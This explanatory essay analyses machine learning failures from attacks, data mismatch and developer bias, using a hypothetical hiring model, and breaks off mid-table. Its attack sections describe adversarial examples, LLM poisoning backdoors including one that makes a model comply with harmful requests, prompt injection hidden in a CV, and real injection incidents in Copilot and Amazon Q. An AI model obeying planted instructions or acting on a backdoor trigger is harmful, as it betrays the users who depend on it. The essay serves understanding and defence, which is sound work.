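# Attacks, data mismatch and developer bias as causes of failure in machine learning systems

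## What does it mean to blame a failure on attack, data mismatch or developer bias?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a rule from examples, instead of a person writing it. Engineers call this rule a model. Spam filters, credit scores, face recognition and chatbots all use models, and models make mistakes, some of them serious.

People often blame a machine learning system's failure on one of three causes. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system err, leak information or misbehave. Data mismatch, which researchers usually call distribution shift, means that the cases the system handles in use differ from its training data in a way that matters for the task. Developer bias is a skew in the system's behaviour caused by the prejudices or choices of the people who built it.

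In *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*, Horowitz and Kahn (2020) warn policymakers about causes of failure close to these three. They describe data poisoning (planting data in the training set so that the finished model misbehaves), systematic biases in data sets, and "brittleness" when someone uses an algorithm outside the conditions it was designed for. But they place the bias in the data, while popular talk of biased algorithms often places it in the programmers. This difference is bigger than it looks, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how a model is made.

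### How developers make a model

Suppose a firm receives more job applications than its recruiters can read. It asks developers for a model that decides which applicants to interview.

The team needs a target, the quantity that the model will predict. The firm wants to know who would do the job well, but its records don't show how the people it turned away would have performed. They do show whom the recruiters invited, so the team chooses as its target whether a recruiter would have invited the applicant. That may be a poor proxy for how well the applicant would do the job.

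Next the team collects old applications. It turns each one into features (years of experience, subject of degree, words in the CV) and labels it with the recruiter's decision. The training distribution is the population of applications these records come from, including how common each kind of application is. The team keeps a random part of the records, called the held-out data, out of training.

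Training is a search for the rule with the lowest average loss. A loss is the penalty for one wrong or half-wrong prediction. The average loss is the sum of the penalties over all the training cases, divided by the number of cases:

L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the model, n is the number of applications, xᵢ is the features of application number i, yᵢ is the recruiter's decision on it (1 for an invitation, 0 for a rejection), and ℓ is the penalty. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L(f) is the error rate. Developers usually train with a smoother penalty, because training makes small adjustments to the model and the computer has to measure whether each one helped. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This penalty is about 0.11 when the probability is 90 per cent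 and about 2.3 when it is 10 per cent.

The formula doesn't include the firm's purposes. MITRE, an American research organisation, points out that a system can fail even with perfectly relevant and representative data, because the algorithm only finds a mathematically valid solution, whether or not it fits the intent of the request. Because the formula is an average, rare cases also have little effect on the result. If one application in fifty comes from a former soldier, the model can get every one of those wrong and lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

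Before release, the team measures the average loss on the held-out applications. It then picks a threshold, the score above which an applicant gets an invitation, and deploys the model on live applications. The held-out test is good at exposing a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it can't expose a bad target because the held-out labels come from the same recruiters as the training labels.

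### What the test score assumes

Once at work, the model meets new applications, and the population that supplies them is the deployment distribution. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the deployment distribution. The held-out score estimates

E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)],

the loss to expect on a case that comes from P. The firm will have to live with E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)], the loss to expect on a case from Q. If P and Q are the same, so are the two numbers. If P and Q differ, nothing guarantees that the numbers will be close.

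More testing of the same kind does not help. If a model's true error rate on P is 10 per cent, a test on 1,000 held-out cases will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of that rate. A million cases would shrink the margin to almost nothing, but the estimate would still apply only to P. The old records can't be used to establish whether next year's applicants will resemble last year's.

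The assumption can also fail suddenly. *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the COVID-19 pandemic affected models that had nothing to do with disease. Shoppers abruptly changed what they bought, which disrupted online retailers' algorithms, along with models for inventory and fraud. CSET explains that a previously reliable signal had stopped being reliable. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses "deceptively capable" to describe systems that do well in the laboratory, sometimes better than people, and then fail when conditions change. Such systems can mislead people who treat a score for P as a score for Q.

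### Three ways for the screening model to fail

An applicant could attack the firm's model by working out which words raise the score and hiding them in his CV in white type, where no recruiter will notice them. Data mismatch could arise if the firm opened an office abroad and the model had to score CVs listing schools and job titles that hardly occur in its training data. Developer bias could cause a failure if a programmer who believes that people with career gaps lack commitment added a rule that marks them down.

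In each case, some of the wrong people get interviews. A rejected applicant who sees only the rejection cannot tell which of these happened.

The programmer with views about career gaps has a developer prejudice, meaning a hostile attitude or false belief about a group of people. If a colleague with no such views added the same rule because an old manual recommended it, the applicants would fare exactly the same, but the rule would be a developer choice without prejudice behind it. Developers make many such choices, including the target, the data, the features and the threshold. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term "design-driven bias" for the results of such decisions, including those about feature selection, training objectives and evaluation metrics. It distinguishes this from "data-driven bias", which enters because historical records carry the inequalities of the society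 that produced them.

The screening model shows how hard it is to separate the two in practice. Suppose the old recruiters disliked hiring women. Their decisions are the labels, so the data are biased, but the developers chose those decisions as the target. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, distinguishes where a bias is located from who bears moral or legal responsibility for it, and that seems the right way to handle this case. The bias is in the records, but responsibility might fall on the recruiters, the developers who copied them, the firm, or all of them. It would still be false to say that the programmers were prejudiced, and replacing them would produce the same model again.

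### What "bias" can mean

Much of the trouble comes from the word "bias". CNAS (2018) defines it very broadly as a deviation from a standard, and adds that it is not always a problem. Under that definition, what counts as bias depends on which standard is used.

In statistics, bias is systematic error rather than random error. An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions differs from the true value. A survey of applicants that misses everyone who applied on paper is biased in this sense, even if leaving them out wrongs no one.

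In the literature on fairness, bias usually means a group disparity, which is a difference in error rates or outcomes between groups of people. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020) defines group bias in a way that a computer can check, as a statistically significant difference in a model's performance between demographic groups on some measure. The paper uses four measures, including accuracy disparity, which compares how often the model is right about each group, and demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. The screening model could be right about women as often as about men and still invite a smaller share of women, so whether it "has bias" depends on the measure.

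In ordinary speech, bias means prejudice, an attitude a person holds. A model has no attitudes, so it can't be biased in this sense, though its makers can.

Bias in any one of the three senses can occur without the others. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024), drawing on work by Danks and London from 2017, describes the most important case. Data collection can be free of statistical bias, and can generalise well to new cases, while the resulting decisions are biased in a moral or legal sense because the data accurately record an unjust history. If the firm's recruiters disliked hiring women, its archive is a complete and accurate record of unfair decisions, and correcting the sampling would not help the women. It is also possible for a prejudiced programmer to work on a part of the system where the prejudice affects nobody.

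Sometimes a single problem involves two senses of "bias". *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) studies medical algorithms whose performance may differ by race, where patients' records often lack reliable information about race. Analysts then have to work with probabilities of group membership, and errors in those probabilities distort the measured disparity. The paper therefore estimates the statistical bias in an assessment of algorithmic bias.

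The term "bias" is also sometimes used in a way that includes data mismatch. A 2018 CNAS paper traces bias to designers whose goals reflect their own leanings, to the people who collected the data, and to training data that do not represent the operating environment. The last of these is data mismatch. Under this usage, "the system failed because of bias" could mean almost anything except an attack.

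### Why it failed and what followed

If "bias" means a group disparity, that sentence also describes the harm without giving its cause. An attacker could produce a disparity against women by poisoning the training data, the firm could produce one by moving into a new market, and a developer could produce one by choosing the target variable carelessly.

In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) separate harm from cause. They code each incident by its consequences, such as physical, financial or social harm, and separately by agency, the degree of human intention behind it, which is part of the cause. Agency runs from accidental (nobody could reasonably have foreseen the incident) through negligent (somebody could have) and intentional to malicious. They code a group of biased systems, including a hiring model at Amazon, as accidental, and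 face recognition systems that failed on black people as negligent. Both codes are debatable, and Scott and Yampolskiy concede that judgements of agency are unavoidably subjective.

They are less strict about what counts as a failure. They formally define it as a system not performing its expected function, yet their list includes Chinese censorship software. They say this software does exactly what its makers intended, but they include it because many Western observers would consider its effects harmful. This matters particularly for developer prejudice, because a programmer who wants to exclude a group and builds a model that does so has software that works. CNAS similarly observed in 2018 that a system whose objective accurately reflects its designers' values is in one sense well designed. Such a system fails only by an outside standard, which might be that of the firm, the law or the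 applicants.

### Two published classifications

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) is meant to cover all known kinds of failure in one document for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. Its main division is between intentional failures, where an adversary is trying to subvert the system, and unintentional ones, where the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

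The intentional side has eleven entries. In seven of them, the attacker sends the system queries or data much as any user might, without breaking access rules in the traditional sense. The unintentional side has six entries. One is distributional shift, illustrated by two game-playing agents that learned to avoid lava in a simulation and failed when the experimenters moved the lava slightly. The others are reward hacking (the system scores well on the stated goal in a way nobody wanted), side effects, natural adversarial examples (inputs that fool the model without being altered by an attacker), common corruptions such as fog or noise in an image, and incomplete testing.

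The scheme has no entry for programmers' prejudice. The nearest is probably reward hacking, but that concerns a gap between what the designer asked for and what the designer meant, and a prejudiced programmer may have asked for exactly what they meant. The scheme does include developers among its intentional failures, as malicious providers who plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for misbehaviour) in a model they sell.

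Dividing failures by intention also separates some that are technically alike. Noise in an X-ray image is a perturbation attack if an attacker added it, but a common corruption if it came from a bad scanner. Researchers can also disagree about the intention behind the same incident. Siva Kumar and colleagues class Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, under poisoning attacks. Scott and Yampolskiy, writing in the same year, code Tay's turn to racism as accidental and trace it to concept and design. Neither classification is obviously wrong, since users fed Tay the racist material and Microsoft built a system that would learn from it.

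The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published another scheme in 2023, in Puscas's *AI and International Security*. It divides the risks of the technology itself into safety, security and human–machine interaction. Security covers deliberate attacks, and safety covers unintended failures inherent in the technology, including distributional shift. Puscas reprints five of the six unintended failures from the 2019 list, leaving out incomplete testing. She mentions biased data sets only briefly, as a result of careless curation. The bias she discusses at length is automation bias, the tendency of users to rely too much on a machine's output.

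Puscas illustrates the human side with the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. The operators had confusing displays, too little training and only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. Puscas holds that the system itself did not fail. That is debatable, since Puscas also reports that exercises had already shown it could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

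Both classifications have clear categories for attack and data mismatch, but neither has one for developer prejudice. That omission is weak evidence about how often prejudice is to blame. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted a classification that security teams could use, and Puscas wrote for diplomats who worry about war, so neither had much reason to look for unfairness in hiring. The people who study these problems have also tended to work separately, and CSET (2023) recommended that researchers on attacks consult those who work on bias and robustness.

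## How does an attacker make a machine learning system fail?

An applicant who wants an interview could break into the firm's computers and change his score. This would attack the firm's software, so the quality of the model would make no difference. He could instead write a CV that the model scores wrongly. Both are attacks on the system, but they require largely different defences.

### Breaking the software and exploiting the model

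Attackers can exploit the same bugs in machine learning systems as in other software. A buffer overflow, for example, lets oversized input spill into neighbouring memory, where it can change what the program does. Siva Kumar and colleagues list such exploits separately because the attacker doesn't touch the learning algorithm. An image recognition system may mislabel an image only because another program it relies on has a bug. They also describe tampering with models that developers download and adapt. Researchers who checked one public collection found a model whose digital fingerprint didn't match the one its authors had published, and 22 models with no fingerprint.

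These problems have familiar remedies. A programmer can find and correct the faulty line of code, a fingerprint check detects a swapped file, and passwords and permissions keep most outsiders away from the records.

These defences do little against an attacker who exploits what the model has learned. The rule for scoring CVs is a set of numbers learned in training, sometimes billions of them, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The code runs as its programmers intended but still produces the wrong answer. Permissions don't help either, because most of the attacks that Siva Kumar and colleagues list break no access rule. The applicant sends a CV, as the firm invites the public to do, so a log of his visit would look like everyone else's.

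Attackers can also use queries to extract information from a system. In one experiment, researchers rebuilt a commercial service's credit-risk model within ten minutes, using its answers to 1,150 queries. In another, researchers reconstructed faces from a face recognition model so well that people could pick the right person out of a line-up with 95 per cent accuracy. Any single query in these attacks could have come from a customer. The owner can slow the attacker down by limiting the number of queries, but can't refuse them all without shutting down the service.

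The firm still needs conventional security, because someone with a stolen password can do a lot of damage. But even with perfect conventional security, the firm could interview the wrong people.

### Small changes to the input

Training adjusts the model to lower the loss and leaves the inputs as they are. An attacker who alters an input does the reverse. He leaves the model as it is and looks for the small change to the input that raises the loss most. If x is the list of features in his application, y is the right answer and δ (delta) is the list of changes he makes, he wants to find

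max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with no feature changed by more than ε.

The attacker alters the input only within a limit, ε (epsilon), beyond which the change would be obvious or impossible. For a photograph, the limit might be a shift in brightness too small to see. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

Suppose the firm's model computes the score x₁ + 0.5 × x₂ from two features, x₁ and x₂, and the firm invites everyone who scores at least 1. An applicant at (0.4, 0.6) scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the firm rejects him, which we assume is the right decision. To pass by changing only one feature, he would have to raise x₁ by 0.3 or x₂ by 0.6. If he raises both, 0.2 each is enough, because (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

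Spreading the change over more features makes each shift smaller. Suppose the model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the applicant again scores 0.7. He raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers every other feature by 0.03. Each shift adds only 0.0003 to his score, but together they add 0.3, and he passes. If the model had 100,000 features with weights of the same size, shifts of 0.0003 would be enough.

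Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument in general form, as the linear explanation of adversarial examples. If a model has n features whose weights have an average size of m, an attacker who can shift each feature by ε can move the score by ε × m × n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of features, even though the limit on each shift stays the same. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values, so an attacker can change the model's answer without changing any of them much.

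The shifts have to be in the right directions. If the applicant moved each of his 1,000 features up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and his score would typically change by about 0.01. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against an attacker. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training networks on noisy images, the networks still got between 86 and 90 per cent of adversarial examples wrong.

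A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but a computer can still calculate how steeply the loss rises or falls as each input feature increases. These slopes make up the gradient, and developers use the same kind of calculation on the model's own numbers during training. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every feature by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raised the loss. One such step made a network that reads handwritten digits misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6 per cent. The changes were visible, at up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed a larger network's answer on a colour photograph, with shifts of about the smallest size an ordinary image file can record.

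Linearity is a less certain explanation of why networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Within each small region of possible inputs, the networks it studied behave like a different weighted sum. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the trained networks they lay in different regions, and the networks' output was less linear along the attacker's direction than along a random one. I think this is good evidence against the linear explanation for neural networks.

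The arithmetic still holds for models that are weighted sums, and it shows that even a very simple model can have this weakness.

So far the attacker has known the model's weights, which a real applicant would not. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker can see inside the model, and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, work out which changes to an input fool it, and try the same changes on the real model. This often works, because models with different designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes, but it is less reliable than a direct attack. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, examples designed against one network fooled another 40.9 per cent of the time, compared with 89.4 per cent for examples designed directly against that kind of network.

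An attacker can change a job application less freely than a photograph. He can't adjust his years of experience by 0.03 without lying, and adding a word to a CV changes the features in discrete steps. But he chooses the words, and a model that reads text may have thousands of features that depend on them. Physical objects can be adversarial examples too. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who designed sunglasses that stopped a face recognition system from identifying the wearer.

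### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can reach the training data can change the rule itself. If the firm retrains its model every year on the latest applications, anyone who can plant records among them has some influence over next year's model. The effects can be large. In an experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers poisoned a medical data set used to predict doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Malicious records at a rate of 8 per cent changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half of the patients.

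Testing might well reveal damage on that scale, but a backdoor is harder to notice. If the firm's model invited anyone whose CV contained a rare trigger phrase, it could still do very well on the held-out applications, since almost none of them would contain the phrase.

Large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, are vulnerable to poisoning because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of that text, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, bigger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would therefore have to plant more poisoned text.

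Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

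The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to plant a backdoor, which was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the models' writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

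The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. An attacker who needed to control 0.1 per cent of the same training text would have had to plant about 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

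This is surprising, because training minimises an average, and 250 documents hardly affect an average over billions of tokens. One plausible reason is that the clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on more of it dilutes the poisoned documents but does little to remove the association they taught. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution.

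The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data for other backdoors. In one experiment, the researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, to create a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to this attack's success.

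Souly and colleagues showed that the size of a training set gives little protection in itself, but they did not show that 250 web pages could corrupt any chatbot. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour, and gibberish is a fairly harmless result. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the later training that developers use to make a model safe. In their German experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers harder than writing them.

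### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose the firm replaces its scoring model with a large language model. The developers write an instruction such as "Read this CV and say whether to interview the applicant", and the system adds the CV after it. An applicant could include a sentence in his CV that instructs the model to recommend him. If the model follows this instruction, he has carried out a prompt injection without computing a gradient or having access to the training data.

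The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens, which may include the developers' instructions, the user's request and any documents or web pages that the system has fetched. Most programs keep instructions and data apart. A well-written database program, for example, treats a customer's name as data, so nothing the customer types there can become a command. A language model has been trained to follow instructions in text, so it may also follow the one in the CV.

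Developers can put markers around the CV and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. This helps to some extent, but the model's response to the markers is learned from examples. The model will usually follow the instruction, just as an image classifier will usually recognise a stop sign, but an attacker can look for wording that makes it fail. The separation in the database program isn't learned, so no wording can get around it.

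*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its designers have forbidden, such as giving dangerous advice. In a prompt injection, a third party gets the model to act against its user. The applicant is a third party because the firm is the user, and he corrupts the firm's decision. The possible harm grows with what the system can do. If the model only writes recommendations, the firm wastes an interview. If the model can also read the firm's email and send messages, an instruction in a CV could make it send out other applicants' details.

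### How well do the defences hold?

Researchers have studied defences against altered images for longest. The main one is adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to be as hard as possible for the current model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used so far is

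min over f of E_P[ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], with no feature changed by more than ε.

The inner part is the attacker's problem, and the outer part is ordinary training. The computer alters each image in a training batch in several small steps, commonly ten, to raise the loss. It then adjusts the model to do better on the altered images, with their original labels. The adjusted model has new weak points, so the computer must find new alterations for the next batch. Each round of training therefore takes about nine times as much computation.

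The screening model's score is a weighted sum, so the most an attacker can add to it is ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. That total is 1.5 in the model with two features and 10 in the model with a thousand. Adversarial training favours rules with a smaller total, which tend to rely on a few strong features rather than many weak ones.

In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced their network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but they had trained and tested it with the same one-step attack, and later researchers developed stronger ones. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the full range. In an early version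 of the ranking, an undefended network classified 94.78 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly and 0.00 per cent under attack. By late 2020, the best defended network classified 65.87 per cent correctly under attack.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking. These were the most robust ones on three collections of images:

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
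|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three used the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step that blocks small variations in an adversarially trained network's internal signals. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so better results may be possible now. The table shows that adversarial training works but somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and that it is far from a complete defence.

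A score of 75 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it is an average across images and an attacker can often choose which image to use. An attacker with a one in four chance on each of four images would succeed at least once about 68 per cent of the time, if the chances were independent. The score also covers only changes within the limit. It doesn't measure what happens if the attacker rotates the picture or sticks something on it.

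Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether bigger models and more data would close the gap. They trained many models of different sizes, reached 74 per cent on CIFAR-10, and extrapolated from the results. The curves levelled off near 90 per cent, which was also about how well humans did in their small study, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer looked like what their labels said. They estimated that reaching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the best chips then available. The remaining gap is smaller when measured against 90 per cent instead of 100, but closing it would still take a great deal of computing.

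This approach is harder to apply to language. There is no obvious equivalent of 3 per cent of a pixel's range, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and nobody can list every way of phrasing an instruction. Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

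Developers have often tested their defences for language models on a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change his approach. Security engineers call him an adaptive attacker and normally assume that he knows how the defence works. A filter that blocks all known malicious sentences may be useless against someone who spends a few hours rephrasing them. Nasr and colleagues found that published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections mostly fail against adaptive attackers.

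The order of events favors the defender more when the attack is poisoning. Anthropic argues that the attacker must commit first, choosing documents before the developers inspect the data and test the finished model. The developers can filter the training text, look for backdoors or continue training on clean data. The argument is reasonable, but this advantage only helps developers who check, and 250 documents among hundreds of millions are hard to find.

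### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of these results come from experiments in which the researchers controlled both the attack and the system they attacked. The attacks in the image rankings work on published models, and Souly and colleagues planted documents in their own training data. They came closer to real conditions when they used the public fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, to poison it, but this affected only their own copy. These experiments show that an attack is possible under stated conditions, but not that anyone has used it to do harm.

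In an early case of an attack by members of the public, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. More recent cases involve assistants that can read private files or act on a user's behalf. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak internal information without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The only people known to have exploited it were the researchers who reported it.

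The following month, a real intruder got into Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for programmers, and inserted plain-English instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released a version of the product that contained them, but according to the company, a mistake in the inserted code stopped it from running. The intruder had got in through a badly configured access token, an ordinary security flaw with a standard fix. The instructions would have been harmless in a program that didn't act on plain-English text.

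## What goes wrong when the data in use differ from the training data?

The firm's model can fail even if every applicant is honest and nobody has tampered with the training data, because next year's applications may differ from the old ones in a way that matters for the decision. The held-out score measures performance only on the training distribution P, so the firm can't use it to tell whether the model will fail on the deployment distribution Q.

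*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that data in use can come to differ from training data. The people who collect the training data may skew them, for example by leaving illegible characters out of a collection of handwriting. Conditions may change after the data are collected, so a model that predicts electricity demand from past use and weather can fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. An input may also fit none of the model's categories, such as a picture of a fox given to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats.

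### What can change

Let x stand for an applicant's features, and let y be 1 if the applicant is suitable and 0 if not. Assume for now that the old recruiters judged suitability correctly. The share of applications with a particular x and y then splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common applications with features x are, and P(y | x) is the chance that an applicant with those features is suitable (or unsuitable). P(y) is the share of all applicants who are suitable, and P(x | y) describes what applications from suitable and unsuitable people look like. Researchers classify shifts by which of these probabilities change and which stay fixed.

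In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome doesn't:

Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x).

Suppose an applicant with no experience has a 10 per cent chance of being suitable, and each year of experience adds 5 percentage points until the chance levels off at 60 per cent after ten years. If nearly everyone in the training data has less than ten years' experience, a straight line fits those data very well. Then the firm starts to advertise for senior staff. The line gives an applicant with sixteen years' experience a 90 per cent chance, when the true figure is still 60. A model that had learned the whole relation correctly would still be accurate for senior applicants, but this one was fitted to data that included almost none of them.

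In a label shift, the share of each outcome changes, but suitable applicants look as they did before, and so do unsuitable ones:

Q(y) ≠ P(y), but Q(x | y) = P(x | y).

This could happen if the firm advertised on a general job site and drew many more unsuitable people.

In a concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes:

Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x).

If the firm replaces its accounting software, ten years' experience with the old product may no longer matter much. The right hiring decisions can then change even if the CVs are identical to last year's.

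These categories overlap. Under label shift, the chance that someone with a given CV is suitable usually changes too, which makes label shift a concept shift by Tamang and colleagues' definition. Label shift is still worth keeping separate because the firm can often correct for it without new labels.

### A worked label shift

Suppose the model catches 80 per cent of suitable applicants and rejects 90 per cent of unsuitable ones. These are the results for 1,000 applicants before and after the firm advertises on the job site:

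| | 30% suitable | 5% suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 50 |
| Suitable applicants invited | 240 | 40 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited | 70 | 95 |
| Share of invited applicants who are suitable | 77% | 30% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 87% | 89.5% |

The model hasn't changed, and its error rate for each kind of applicant is the same as before. But most of its interviews now go to unsuitable people, because many more of them apply. Its overall accuracy has gone up slightly, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would think the model had improved.

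If the model outputs reliable probabilities, the correction is simple. An applicant's odds are the chance that they are suitable divided by the chance that they aren't. For a random applicant, the odds fall from 30/70 to 5/95, which means they are multiplied by about 0.12, and every individual applicant's odds are multiplied by the same factor. Someone whom the model rates at 50 per cent now has about an 11 per cent chance of being suitable. To invite only people who are more likely than not to be suitable, the firm would have to raise its threshold to 89 per cent on the model's uncorrected scale.

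The firm can also work out the new share of suitable applicants without checking any applicants. If that share is π, the model invites 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) of all applicants, which is 31 per cent when π is 0.3. If the invitation rate drops to 13.5 per cent, π must be 0.05. This works only if the shift is a label shift. If the job has changed instead, the calculation still gives a precise figure, but the figure is meaningless.

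### Shortcuts and underspecification

Some models are much more fragile than others under the same shift, partly because they rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not reliably in use. Suppose a nearby college trains its students well and gives them all the same CV template. In the archive, the template predicts an invitation. Training favours anything that lowers the average loss, so the model may learn to recognise the template alongside or instead of the skills. The held-out applications come from the same archive, so the template predicts invitations equally well there. It stops being a useful predictor when the college puts the template online, or when the firm recruits in a country where nobody uses it.

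The training data also may not determine which rule the model learns. Suppose the college teaches its students to use the firm's accounting software, and hardly anyone else in the archive knows it. One model could rely on whether applicants know the software and another on whether they attended the college. If 98 per cent of old applicants did both or neither, the models' predictions differ for only 2 per cent of them, so their held-out error rates can't differ by more than two percentage points. Abroad, many applicants know the software and none attended the college. If the predictions differ for 40 per cent of applicants abroad, and the model that relies on the software is right in three-quarters of those cases, its error rate will be 20 percentage points lower.

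In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, and found that models with nearly equal held-out scores could behave quite differently on harder tests. Held-out scores therefore give developers almost no basis for choosing between such models.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's own mark

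A clear demonstration of a shortcut comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on new patients from the same places and on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The three sources provided 158,323 X-rays in total.

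They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH looked excellent on new X-rays from the same two sources, with an AUC of 0.931, but its AUC was only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. When it was tested on each source separately, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, no real improvement over networks trained on X-rays from one source.

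The explanation is that pneumonia was much more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2 per cent) than in those from NIH (1.2 per cent). Most of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and most of those without it came from NIH. Zech and colleagues showed that a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by where the X-ray came from would reach 0.861 on the combined test. A network can easily learn that rule if it can recognise the source, and another network that they trained to do this was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from each place. It used signs such as the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the source.

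Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. Every set drew half its patients from each place and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each place varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
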